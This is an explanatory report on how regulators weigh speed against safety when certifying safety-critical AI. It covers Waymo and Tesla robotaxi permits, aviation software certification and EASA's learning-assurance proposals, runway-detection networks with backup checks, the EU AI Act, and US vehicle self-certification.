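# Testing and Certifying Safety-Critical AI: How Regulators Weigh Speed of Deployment Against Public Safety

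## What regulators decide when they approve safety-critical AI

Safety-critical AI is AI whose failure can directly kill or injure people, such as software that drives a car or directs a patient's treatment. Governments regulate the release of most such systems, and regulators have to decide whether a system is safe enough, for which uses, and on what evidence, usually before the evidence is complete.

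On 14 August 2026, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid passenger transport in the state, allowed the driverless taxi company Waymo to expand its service area. The new territory includes the rest of the San Francisco Bay Area, Sacramento, and Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border, according to *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026). Waymo planned to start with San Diego.

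Two agencies had to agree, and *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (Huneycutt, 2026) describes what each one reviews. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may use public roads, and it grants a permit only if it is satisfied that they pose no "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. The Commission reviews a passenger safety plan, which covers matters such as hostile strangers, complaints, and how a blind rider finds the right car. The DMV had agreed in November 2025. The Commission's staff took another six and a half months from Waymo's application, and during that time asked for more detail on children riding alone and on the safety of riders when the service breaks down.

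Twenty-nine organisations and individuals wrote in support, among them Mothers Against Drunk Driving and several associations of blind people. Many expected fewer collisions and deaths. San Diego's public transit agency protested because it feared that stalled cars would block its buses and trolley tracks, and it cited a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 as an example. It also wanted local governments to have a say. The staff set the protest aside without judging whether the fear was sound, because they considered road safety the DMV's responsibility and thought local control belonged in a separate rule-making.

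Three months later the DMV withdrew part of the permission, barring Waymo from California's freeways from 11 November and citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101, and in a separate incident a car tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incidents had involved no injuries or collisions. After the ban and an incident at a San Diego trolley station, local transport officials renewed their demand for local control of driverless vehicles (Murga, 2026, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*).

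### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can err by approving a harmful system or by holding back a beneficial one, where harm and benefit are judged against what the system replaces. A driverless car that sometimes kills people may still be beneficial if the human drivers it replaces kill more, and a diagnostic program with a low error rate may be harmful if it displaces a doctor with a lower one. According to Maxwell, Waymo estimates from more than 220 million driverless miles that its cars have 94% fewer serious-injury collisions than human drivers. If that is roughly right, and if its rides replace trips with human drivers, then each month without the service leads to avoidable injuries in San Diego. If the estimate overstates the cars' safety, expanding the service could endanger people in new cities.

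A little decision theory makes the trade plain. Let *p* be the probability that the system is harmful, *H* the harm from approving it if it is, and *B* the benefit lost by holding it back if it is beneficial. Approval has the lower expected loss when

*p* × *H* < (1 − *p*) × *B*, or equivalently *p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If the harm *H* equals the benefit *B*, a regulator should approve whenever the chance of harm *p* is below one half. If *H* is nine times *B*, *p* has to be below one in ten. People who agree on every test result can still disagree about approval because they put different values on *H* and *B*. The formula also leaves out time. Another year of trials can give a regulator a better estimate of *p*, but if the system turns out to be beneficial, the delay will have led to deaths or poorer health that earlier approval would have prevented.

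Approving a harmful system is a much more visible error than holding back one that would have saved lives. The victims of a harmful system can be identified, and their relatives and lawyers can ask who signed the permit. The people whom a held-back system would have saved die in ordinary crashes or of ordinary diseases, and no investigator traces their deaths to the regulator's decision. Those deaths appear only as a difference between two statistics. The same asymmetry was present when a driverless Waymo vehicle ran over a nine-year-old cat in October 2025. The press reported that the cat's name was KitKat. Elon Musk, who runs Waymo's rival Tesla, answered that "many pets will be saved by autonomy", but nobody could identify which pets those would be.

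Regulators have a reason to lean towards caution, since they are blamed for approving a harmful system but seldom for delaying a useful one. This reason is weaker when the benefits are easy to see or the harm is not. In California, those who stood to gain from Waymo's expansion were organised and easy to identify, and supporters outnumbered protesters by 29 to 2. According to *Regulating Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (Li, Williams and colleagues, 2023), a medical program trained on unrepresentative data may do damage that shows only across a whole population, perhaps decades after its release. A patient whom such a program misdiagnoses may never learn of it. Regulators are therefore much less likely to be blamed for harm from software that reads scans than for crashes.

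### Where a regulator can step in

Regulators can control a product before it is sold, during a limited release, or after release. Most sectors use all three stages but differ in which they rely on most.

The strictest form of approval is pre-market certification, a formal finding that a product meets safety requirements before anyone sells or uses it. For vehicles in the European Union, this means type approval, in which an authority must approve a design before the maker may sell any vehicle built to it. For many other products the EU uses conformity assessment, in which the maker or an outside body shows that the product meets the law. For riskier products the outside body is a notified body, which a member state has authorised to do this work. Medical devices that pass carry the CE mark. Self-certification is less work for the regulator, because the maker declares that its product meets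 the rules and starts selling, and the regulator checks afterwards.

*Food and Drug Regulation* (2024), part of a report by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, explains that the United States sorts medical devices by risk. Most devices in Class I, the lowest-risk class, need no review before sale. Most in Class II need a premarket notification, or 510(k), in which the maker typically argues that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Most in Class III need full premarket approval. NTIA thought the notification model could reduce harm from limited-risk AI systems but would probably burden developers and might slow or discourage their work.

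Regulators usually control a limited release through a permit to run the system under stated conditions, which they can later tighten or withdraw. For an automated driving system, the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while active, the central condition is the operational design domain, which is the roads, speeds and weather in which the system is designed to work. A permit can also cap the number of vehicles. The US government has allowed Amazon's company Zoox to charge for rides in up to 2,500 cars a year without steering wheels, according to *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides* (Popa, 2026).

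A limited release becomes a staged rollout when each step is wider than the last and depends on evidence from the one before, but permits do not guarantee this. In Nevada, Tesla applied to run up to 5,000 driverless taxis. An interim order of 27 July 2026 allowed ten, restricted them to the Las Vegas Strip, and barred passenger trips on roads with limits above 45 miles per hour (Popa, 2026, *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10*). Twenty-four days later, the state's commissioners approved the full 5,000 for the first year, with up to 1,000 each for Waymo and a company named Aviari. The Nevada Transportation Authority (2026) attached conditions, including crash reports and its prior approval for any change to the operating area. Its announcement gave no results from the ten-car stage, which was too small and too short to show much about how 5,000 cars would perform.

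Post-market monitoring means collecting evidence of how a product performs after release and acting on it. The evidence comes from incident reports, in which the maker or operator must tell the authority about a crash, injury or malfunction. Tesla's interim order required the company to report, within five working days, any crash, security incident, system failure or car disabled on the road. If the reports reveal a defect, the remedy is a recall, which means correcting or withdrawing products already in use. For software, a recall may only require an update.

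Liability gives makers a reason to be careful before any accident, because an injured person can sue them for damages. Certification can weaken this incentive. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal premarket approval of a medical device blocks many injury claims under state law, so the most heavily reviewed devices are among the hardest to sue over.

The table shows the main instruments by sector. Liability in some form applies to every row.

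| Product | Before sale | During limited release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner component | Design approval by the aviation authority, separately or within the aircraft's type certificate | Test flights without paying passengers | Defect reports; orders that oblige airlines to inspect or repair |
| Medical device, US | By class: no review, 510(k) notification or premarket approval | Clinical studies | Adverse-event reports; recall |
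| Medical device, EU | Conformity assessment, with a notified body for all but most low-risk devices; CE mark | Clinical studies | Post-market surveillance; incident reports; recall |
| Car, US | Self-certification to federal standards | Capped exemptions for designs that depart from the standards | Defect investigations; recall |
| Car, EU | Type approval | Small-series approval with a yearly cap | Market checks; recall |
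| Robotaxi, California | Federal self-certification of the car; state permits for testing | DMV deployment permit tied to an operational design domain; Commission approval of the passenger safety plan | Crash reports; restriction or suspension of permits; federal recall |
| General-purpose model | No approval in the US or EU; EU law requires makers of the most capable models to assess risks | The maker's own choice of first users | Serious-incident reports and possible withdrawal under EU law, for the most capable models |

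A general-purpose model is an AI model that people can put to many uses, most of which are not fixed when it is released. Its row is the emptiest partly because the other instruments all depend on someone being able to state what the product is for.

### How machine learning strains the older methods

Engineers developed most of these instruments for machines and conventional software, where people decide in advance what the product should do. The maker of flight-control software writes down each requirement, traces it to the code that fulfils it, and tests the code against it. A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from data. Its developers choose the examples and the training procedure, and training sets millions or billions of numerical parameters, none of which corresponds to a requirement such as "stop for a worker holding a sign". An inspector can test whether a self-driving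 car stops but cannot confirm from its parameters that it always will. Li and colleagues similarly contrast physical objects, for which mechanical tests are fairly easy to devise, with algorithms, whose properties visual inspection cannot establish. They also note that the EU's device rules require a product to be safe and to perform as intended, but not to be explainable.

Learned behaviour can also fail when conditions differ from the training data. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey et al., 2025) describes a "reality gap" between the simulations used to train robots and the physical world, and sees wide scope for accidental injury where the two do not match. For example, a household robot might set a full glass of milk on a tilted table because it fails to predict that the glass will fall. An operational design domain offers some protection by limiting a system to conditions its developers have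 studied, but conditions can also change within the domain, as when a road crew closes a lane overnight. Such changes may explain Waymo's construction-zone incidents, but the cause has not been established publicly. By the summer, the company had acknowledged a technical problem without explaining exactly what went wrong.

Updates complicate approval because developers improve these systems through repeated cycles of use and retraining, while an approval rests on evidence about a particular version. Li and colleagues explain that a maker can gather clean safety evidence by freezing the product, but this means giving up improvements, and if the maker keeps improving it, the evidence no longer matches the current version. They cite the existing evidence requirements as a reason diagnostic AI did not yet learn continuously from live data. Many approved devices contain a model that learned during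 development and then stays fixed. Even then, a maker planning an update may have to ask its notified body whether the change counts as "significant".

A software update can also fail to fix a safety problem. In 2026, Waymo voluntarily stopped freeway rides for six weeks after videos showed its cars driving badly in construction zones. It changed its software and resumed the rides around the end of July, but in November the DMV cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite the corrective action.

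Regulators already have some experience with software that acts without a human. Li and colleagues note that pacemakers and implanted defibrillators have read the heart's signals and delivered treatment in real time for decades. Such systems are harder to regulate when they also learn their behaviour and change often, and Perlo and colleagues judge that existing rules for robots suit these systems badly.

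### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the standard account of why it is hard to decide when to regulate a technology. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that a technology is easy to control early on, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to say what the controls should be. By the time the harms are clear, the technology is part of the economy and daily life, and changing it is slow and expensive. He used the example of the car. An early British royal commission thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

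A regulator that certifies a system before sale acts while the system is still easy to control, but may guard against the wrong hazard because little is known about its effects. Monitoring after release gives the regulator more evidence, though control may then come late. Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to reverse and whose mistakes are easy to detect, which is close to the reasoning behind a staged rollout.

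How hard it is to control a product after deployment depends a good deal on who holds it. Because Waymo runs its own fleet, the DMV could remove its driverless cars from California's freeways by amending one permit, even though the company was operating in 15 metropolitan areas by then. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the company then stopped freeway rides in its other markets as well. A carmaker that has sold a million vehicles has to get a repair to a million owners, which it can sometimes do by software update. A developer that has published a model's parameters for anyone to download cannot get the copies back.

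## The case for certifying AI before it reaches the public

Supporters of pre-market certification usually start with aviation, where an authority examines a design before it carries paying passengers. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA (2026), told Asian and Pacific regulators in September that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, asks that AI meet "the same standards as any other system in civil aviation", according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, and considers "black box" systems, whose workings nobody can follow, unsuitable for safety-critical tasks. The preamble to the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, sets a similar aim of ensuring that "only safe and otherwise compliant products" reach the market.

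One argument for certifying AI before release is that makers who cannot sell without good evidence have a strong reason to produce it. Once a product is on sale, further studies cost the maker money and may turn up a reason to stop selling, and the regulator must prove a defect while customers already depend on the product. Medicine offers a rough test of this argument. Between 1938 and 1962, American drug makers had to show that a new drug was safe but not that it worked. Congress then required proof of effectiveness as well, and the Food and Drug Administration reviewed the drugs already on sale. By 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. The comparison is imperfect because it concerns benefit rather than danger, but the makers had had years to find out that these products were ineffective, and the market had not pushed them to do so.

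Supporters also point out that recalls and damages can't help people who have already been killed. Software makes this problem worse, because a flaw in an automated driving system is present in every car running the same version and may injure several people before anyone sees a pattern.

AI can also harm people who never chose to use it. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who had no part in the trial, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Three years later the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, complained that Tesla was releasing unfinished driving software to customers and so testing it on public roads with little oversight. Nobody agreed to share the road with learner drivers either, but a public authority tests those drivers before it licenses them. Supporters see certification as the equivalent for machines, with an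 accountable body deciding on behalf of bystanders who cannot be asked one by one.

### From the severity of a failure to its permitted probability

Aviation authorities require more evidence of safety when a failure could do more damage. Engineers list every function of the aircraft, ask what would happen if it failed, and grade how severe the effects would be. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) sets out the scale the industry uses. Each grade has a maximum allowed probability of failure and a design assurance level, from D for minor effects to A for catastrophic ones. The level determines how many objectives the software's developers must meet under DO-178C, the industry's software standard.

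| Worst effect of the failure | Permitted probability per flight hour | Level | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| Major: much thinner safety margins, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |

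The figure of one in a billion has a simple origin, which EASA's guidance on airliner systems explains. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which gave a budget of one system-caused accident per ten million hours. They then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, and divided the budget equally:

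(1 / 1,000,000) × (1 / 10) × (1 / 100) = 1 / 1,000,000,000.

Nobody can test a system for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. For hardware, engineers measure how often each part fails and add backup parts until the combined probability of failure is low enough. Software fails when an input triggers a design mistake, not because it wears out, and engineers have no accepted way to estimate how often undiscovered mistakes will cause failures. DO-178C therefore sets requirements for how people write and check the software, and a level A rating is not a measured failure rate. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites the one-in-a-billion limit as proof that regulators can set verifiable numerical thresholds for complex systems, which overstates what they can verify about the software in those systems.

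The record is still impressive. Levy and Perl report that no commercial crash has yet been traced to a failure of software certified under the standard. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes are consistent with this claim only because the software worked as specified. Accident investigation, pilot training and maintenance also contribute to aviation's safety, and the record does not show how much of that safety is due to certification.

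### What a neural network cannot show

Under the DO-178C standard, developers trace each requirement to its code and tests. They first break the requirements into detailed "low-level" ones and write code for each. For a rule such as "sound a warning below 500 feet if the wheels are up", a programmer writes a line or two of code, and a tester tries each combination of height and wheel position. An inspector can also start from any line of code and trace it back to the requirement that explains why it is there.

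A neural network that recognises runways has no such line. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, went through the standard's objectives and found several that a network cannot meet:

- **Tracing requirements to code.** The links would have to lead to the network's weights, the parameters that training sets, and none of those corresponds to a requirement.
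- **Reviewing the detailed requirements.** In the workflow they propose, the trained network itself takes the place of the low-level requirements. A reviewer cannot read millions of weights and judge whether they are accurate and consistent.
- **Showing that the tests cover every requirement.** This depends on the same missing links.

Another objective requires testers to show that their tests exercise the code, which means every statement at level C and every condition that can affect a decision at level A. In ordinary software, unexercised code may hide an unintended function. For a neural network, the objective is easy to meet and proves almost nothing. The network's code is a short routine that multiplies and adds, and it runs in full whatever the image shows, so a single random image can exercise all of it without showing how the network handles fog.

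The objectives for low-level requirements do not apply at level D. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel conclude that a network could already satisfy the existing standard at that level, provided it stops learning before it goes into service. An example would be a display that points out airport signs to a pilot who is also looking out of the window. Meeting the standard becomes difficult at level C and harder at each level above it.

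### Learning assurance and the unfinished rules

EASA's solution, which it calls learning assurance, requires the applicant to justify the process that produced a network's weights if nobody can trace the weights themselves. The usual engineering sequence is V-shaped, with requirements going down one side to the code and tests coming up the other. EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean put a second V in front of it, making a W. In the first half, developers define the conditions in which the network must work, collect and label representative data, train the network, and test it on data not used in training. In the second half, they install the trained network on the aircraft's computer and verify it again, because a model that works in the laboratory may behave differently on other hardware.

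*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that EASA wants numerical bounds on how well the network performs beyond its training data, and proof that it stays stable across the whole operational design domain, including rare cases. Statistical testing cannot deliver this alone, the paper adds, because no finite set of tests covers every possible input. The domain is also hard to define. According to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026), engineers can state the range of a single condition but may find it almost impossible to say in advance how several interact, for example when weather is involved. Without a full description of the domain, it is difficult to show that the data represent it.

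None of this is binding law yet. EASA published its first regulatory proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It sets general standards for AI that assists people or works alongside them. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) quotes the agency's prediction that these standards "should significantly reduce the operational safety risks" of high-risk uses. The comment period closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not yet published its replies, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). A second proposal will connect the general standards to the rules for particular areas such as aircraft design and airports. In June, EASA (2026) also published draft technical guidance on "advanced automation", in which the human may be remote or absent, and took comments until 12 August.

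Engineers also need a detailed standard. Two industry bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, have been writing one together since 2019, numbered ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the draft covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. Developers may not apply it above level C. The first American ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee aimed to publish in June 2026 but missed that date, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the document as a draft, now due on 31 December.

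The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has relied more on guidance than on rules. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) proposes starting with low-risk uses, relying on industry standards where possible, and separating "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. It also warns against personifying AI, so that responsibility stays with people. The roadmap created no new airworthiness requirements. In 2026, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues still described the documents from both agencies as initial guidance for future certification. For now, an American applicant has to agree with the FAA, case by case, on how a network can satisfy rules that predate it.

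### A runway detector with a conventional backup

Durand and colleagues, two of whom worked for the autonomous-flight company Xwing, include a neural network that finds the runway with an aircraft's camera in an illustrative hazard table. The table classes a wrong reading of the aircraft's pitch angle as catastrophic and limits it to one in a billion approaches. It classes a missed runway as only major, at level C, and limits it to one in 10,000 approaches, a rate that a developer can hope to check against a large set of test images.

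The limit is so mild because in this design the network does not move the controls, and conventional systems, certified in the usual way, bound and monitor its output. One such backup could locate the aircraft by satellite and inertial navigation, take the runway's coordinates from a database, and use geometry to calculate where the runway should appear in the picture. If the network's outline of the runway is close to that position, the aircraft uses it to refine its path. Otherwise, the aircraft ignores the network and either continues on conventional navigation or climbs away to try again.

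A false runway is more dangerous than a missed one, since the network might outline a taxiway with aircraft on it. Say that engineers grade this as hazardous and allow it once in ten million approaches. If the network makes the mistake once in 10,000 approaches, and the geometric check fails to catch it once in a thousand, the combined probability is

(1 / 10,000) × (1 / 1,000) = 1 / 10,000,000,

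which just meets the limit. Neither part had to be anywhere near that good alone. The multiplication holds only if the two fail independently, however. Suppose that the developers labelled the training images with the same outdated map that the check relies on, and that this fools both parts once in a million approaches. The total then rises to about 1.1 in a million, eleven times the limit. A certifier therefore has to spend as much effort on shared causes of failure as on the network.

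The backup also has less information than the network it guards. It can calculate where the runway should be but cannot detect a truck parked on it, and it is of little use if someone jams the satellite signal. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), who also work on runway detection, observe in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to neural networks. They describe monitors that watch for other warning signs, such as flight conditions outside the design domain, images unlike the training data, or odd behaviour inside the network. These monitors help, but a network can fail on an image that resembles its training data and succeed on one that doesn't. Many of the monitors also learn from data, so they raise some of the same questions as the network.

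A second network may serve as a backup where no conventional one exists. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) combined two networks, each needing only level D, into a system that reads airport signs at level C. Different people wrote the networks in different programming languages and trained them on images from different flight simulators. A monitor outputs a result only if both networks name the same sign and draw overlapping boxes around it. The team set the required overlap at 0.32, where 1 would be a perfect match, to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. A stricter setting would catch more errors but leave the pilot without an answer more often. Both sets of images were simulated, so the two networks could still make the same mistakes at real airports.

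Collision avoidance allows a much stronger guarantee. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues studied simplified versions of ACAS X, a new system that tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Engineers had already computed the right advice for each situation on a fine grid, but the full table is too large for an aircraft's computer. A neural network can compress the table, with some errors. The researchers checked the network against every entry and stored the correct advice for the ones it got wrong in a small backup table, which the system checks first. The best networks reproduced at least 97% of the entries, and with the backup table they reproduced all of them. Together, the network and backup table took up almost a thousandth of the original space for horizontal manoeuvres and less than a tenth for vertical ones. This method only works with a complete list of correct answers, and no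 such list can exist for pictures of runways.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act extends the idea of approval before sale well beyond aircraft. A system counts as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside check under EU product law, as most diagnostic software does. It also counts as high-risk if it serves one of the sensitive uses the Act lists, including hiring, policing, the triage of emergency patients, and safety functions in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas and electricity.

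The maker of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life and use training data that are relevant and sufficiently representative. The system must keep logs, allow people to oversee it, and reach a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The maker must also write technical documentation and instructions, run a quality management system, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark. The EU has since postponed the start of these duties.

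Who checks all this depends on the type of system. Under the Act as legislators adopted it in 2024:

| System | Who carries out the conformity assessment |
|---|---|
| Medical devices and other products that already need a notified body | The notified body, which examines the AI requirements within the existing procedure |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | The maker, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications; otherwise a notified body |
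| All other listed uses, including emergency triage and electricity supply | The maker alone |
| Aircraft and cars | Neither under the Act; the authorities for those sectors, under rules that must come to reflect its requirements |

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard, and anyone who follows it is presumed to meet the law. EASA's proposal belongs in the last row because EASA wrote it in response to the Act's high-risk requirements.

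The Act is a weaker example of certification than its reputation suggests. Software that balances a power grid can injure many people if it fails, yet its maker may assess it without any outside body. Levy and Perl cite the legal scholar Martin Ebers, who criticises the Act because makers largely certify themselves. The legislators explained in the preamble that professional certifiers had experience with product safety but little with the other listed uses, so it made sense to limit their role at first. That reasoning is fair for hiring software but less convincing for a power grid, where the danger is physical and of a kind certifiers have long dealt with.

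Levy and Perl object that the Act names no acceptable failure rate. It requires "suitable" accuracy, which leaves the maker and the assessor to decide what is good enough, whereas an aircraft engineer can look up the limit. They propose that an authority publish a maximum failure probability for each use, and that a statistical test check whether the system stays below it. The test came within 1% of the true figure on small collision-avoidance networks, where an exact calculation is possible. But it measures how well a network handles small random changes to inputs it already handles correctly, so it would give little indication of how the network would perform in an unfamiliar kind of scene.

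### Does certification freeze technology?

Critics object that certification locks in old technology, and aviation offers some evidence for this. One version of ACAS X needs at least four gigabytes of memory, even after engineers cut its table to less than a hundredth of its original size. The latest variants of a GE Aerospace flight management computer have 512 megabytes, a fraction of what an ordinary phone has. Certification is only part of the cause, since airliners fly for decades and their electronics have to survive harsh conditions, but the cost of approving every change gives airlines a reason to keep what they have. The committee that SAE and EUROCAE formed in 2019 has also spent seven years on a standard that excludes the two highest levels.

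Defenders reply that certification sets the required level of safety but leaves the method open. Durand and colleagues explain that the authorities recognise acceptable ways of meeting a requirement without prescribing exact practices, and that an applicant can propose new ones. Airbus brought computer-controlled flight into airline service this way in 1988, under special conditions that the authorities wrote for the A320 because existing rules did not cover it. EASA also says that the effort should match the risk. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, and Halldale quotes the agency as saying that low-risk uses will be able to advance faster. A certified network is not allowed to learn in flight, but its maker can retrain it on the ground and submit the new version through a controlled change process.

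This answers the objection for improvements to approved products and for modest new ones, but it is a weaker answer for systems that would take over decisions from the crew. According to Durand and colleagues, EASA's early roadmap foresaw collaboration between humans and machines between 2025 and 2030. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that the agency now expects no approvals at that level before 2035, and none until 2050 for systems that a human cannot override. If he is right, the date has slipped by at least five years. The pilots' association would consider the delay prudent, because it wants humans to keep sole authority over decisions regardless of test results.

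Developers have begun to build systems they think they can get certified. In September, EASA picked ten finalists from 50 entries in a competition it calls the AI Olympics. Ryan describes one finalist, a cockpit assistant from Kairós Aeroespacial that lays out options and uncertainties for the crew in an emergency or when facing another hard decision. Kairós stresses that the software shows its reasoning and that "the pilot remains the decision-maker".

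## The case for early release with makers held responsible

No federal official has to approve the safety of a new car before Americans can buy it. The maker declares that the car meets the federal standards, starts selling it, and is responsible if it turns out to be dangerous. Congress set up this system in 1966. People who want AI released early usually want something similar, with companies free to release their products but required to pay for the harm they do.

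Airbags show why supporters of early release distrust approval in advance. The federal standard of the early 1990s required makers to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man, so makers built bags that inflated very forcefully. The bags passed the test, but by the government's count they killed about 290 people between 1990 and 2008, many of them children and small women sitting close to the dashboard. Some engineers had warned of the danger, but its size became clear only in use. An authority certifying those cars beforehand would have passed them, since its own test had encouraged the forceful inflation. The government estimates that airbags have also saved more than 50,000 lives.

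Automated driving has produced newer examples, though not all of them support the argument. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) mentions driverless cars obstructing emergency crews and Waymo cars repeatedly failing to slow or stop for school buses. Probably nobody could have listed in advance all the ways a driverless car can obstruct a fire crew. But learner drivers in America are taught to stop for school buses, and a tester could easily stage that situation.

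Supporters also argue that a company knows its own software far better than any inspector does. If it has to pay for injuries and repair every car it has sold, it has a reason to use that knowledge, whereas a government test only gives it a reason to pass.

Prior approval can also protect existing companies and designs. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argued in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that governments should allow new technologies by default and deal with harms as they appear, partly because established firms can afford a long review and new ones often can't. Exemptions from vehicle standards are a small-scale test of this argument. General Motors asked in 2018 to deploy a car without a steering wheel, and withdrew the request in 2020 without a decision. It applied again in 2022 for another vehicle, the Origin, and withdrew that request in 2024, also without a decision.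 Because General Motors is a large, established company, its experience is better evidence that approval favours old designs than that it favours old companies. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has since described its traditional handling of such requests as "inadequate" for deciding them on time, in *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026).

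Supporters of early release also argue that safer cars would have saved some of the people who die on the roads during each month of review. Nearly 40,000 people died on American roads in 2024. Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, argues that the injury-law industry is the biggest obstacle to safer cars because it profits from crashes. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy, quoted in CDLLife's *NHTSA wants vehicle safety standards written for human drivers to be updated*, warns that "our adversaries will fill the void" if the United States does not act. How many lives early release would save depends on how safe the systems already are, so the case for it requires a reliable estimate of their safety.

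### How American vehicle law works

Under the 1966 Act, NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. Each one must be practicable, meet a need for safety, and be "stated in objective terms". A federal appeals court explained the last condition in *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a dispute over an early airbag rule. A test is objective if it gives the same result when repeated and if that result comes from instrument readings rather than an official's opinion. The court sent part of the rule back because NHTSA had described the crash dummy too loosely for different laboratories to get the same results.

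The maker then certifies its own vehicles. It decides which tests or calculations to do and puts a label on each vehicle declaring that it complies. NHTSA buys some models and tests them afterwards. In Europe, by contrast, vehicles need type approval before they can be sold.

If a vehicle has a defect that creates an "unreasonable risk" of accidents, NHTSA can order the maker to notify owners and fix the defect for free, even if the vehicle meets every federal safety standard. Makers can contest the order in court, but they start most recalls themselves, often after NHTSA has begun asking questions. The law covers how a vehicle performs as well as how it is built, so bad driving by an automated system can count as a defect. NHTSA says that following up on crash reports helped it open seven investigations and prompted seven recalls between June 2025 and July 2026.

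The Act also leaves injured people free to sue. Complying with a federal standard generally does not protect a carmaker from claims under state law, although the Supreme Court has made exceptions where a claim would conflict with the standard's purpose. The rule is nearly the reverse for the riskiest medical devices, whose makers are protected from many claims once the devices pass federal review. The arrangement for cars is coherent because carmakers can sell without prior approval but can still be sued for damages.

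The weak point is that the standards do not fully cover how a car drives itself. Under standard 135, a car braking from 100 kilometres an hour must be able to stop within 70 metres. Whether it brakes when a child steps into the road used to depend on the driver, and federal law left driver licensing to the states. When NHTSA proposed changes to the brake standard for driverless cars in June 2026, it called this "an independent question relating to Automated Driving System (ADS) performance", according to Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington. No federal standard yet deals with that question as a whole, so an automated system can drive a car into a construction closure without breaking any federal safety standard.

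The closest thing to an exception is standard 127, on automatic emergency braking, which tests whether a car brakes by itself for a vehicle or pedestrian ahead. It covers only that one function and isn't in force yet. NHTSA adopted it in 2024 with a 2029 deadline for large carmakers, and in November 2026 proposed moving the deadline to 2031. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that current systems struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in poor light. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected".

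### Fewer rules on equipment, and a plan for rules on driving

NHTSA spent much of 2026 proposing to remove requirements that assume a human driver. Each of these proposals applies mainly to cars with an automated driving system and no manual controls:

| Standard | Proposed change | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 102, gear display | No display needed | 16 March |
| 103 and 104, windscreen defrosting and wiping | These cars exempt | 16 March |
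| 110, tyre information label | On the left side, since there is no "driver's side" | 1 April |
| 135, brakes | No pedal or hand control; stopping distances unchanged | 26 June |
| 108, lights | Fewer requirements, and specifications for equipment such as cyan lamps | 23 October |

The cyan lamps would signal to other road users that an automated system is driving. Carter (2026), in *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*, suggests that NHTSA drew up the October changes with Tesla in mind. Tesla would gain because its Cybercab has no steering wheel, but so would Amazon's Zoox. NHTSA also plans to revise its rules on mirrors, sun visors, and controls and displays.

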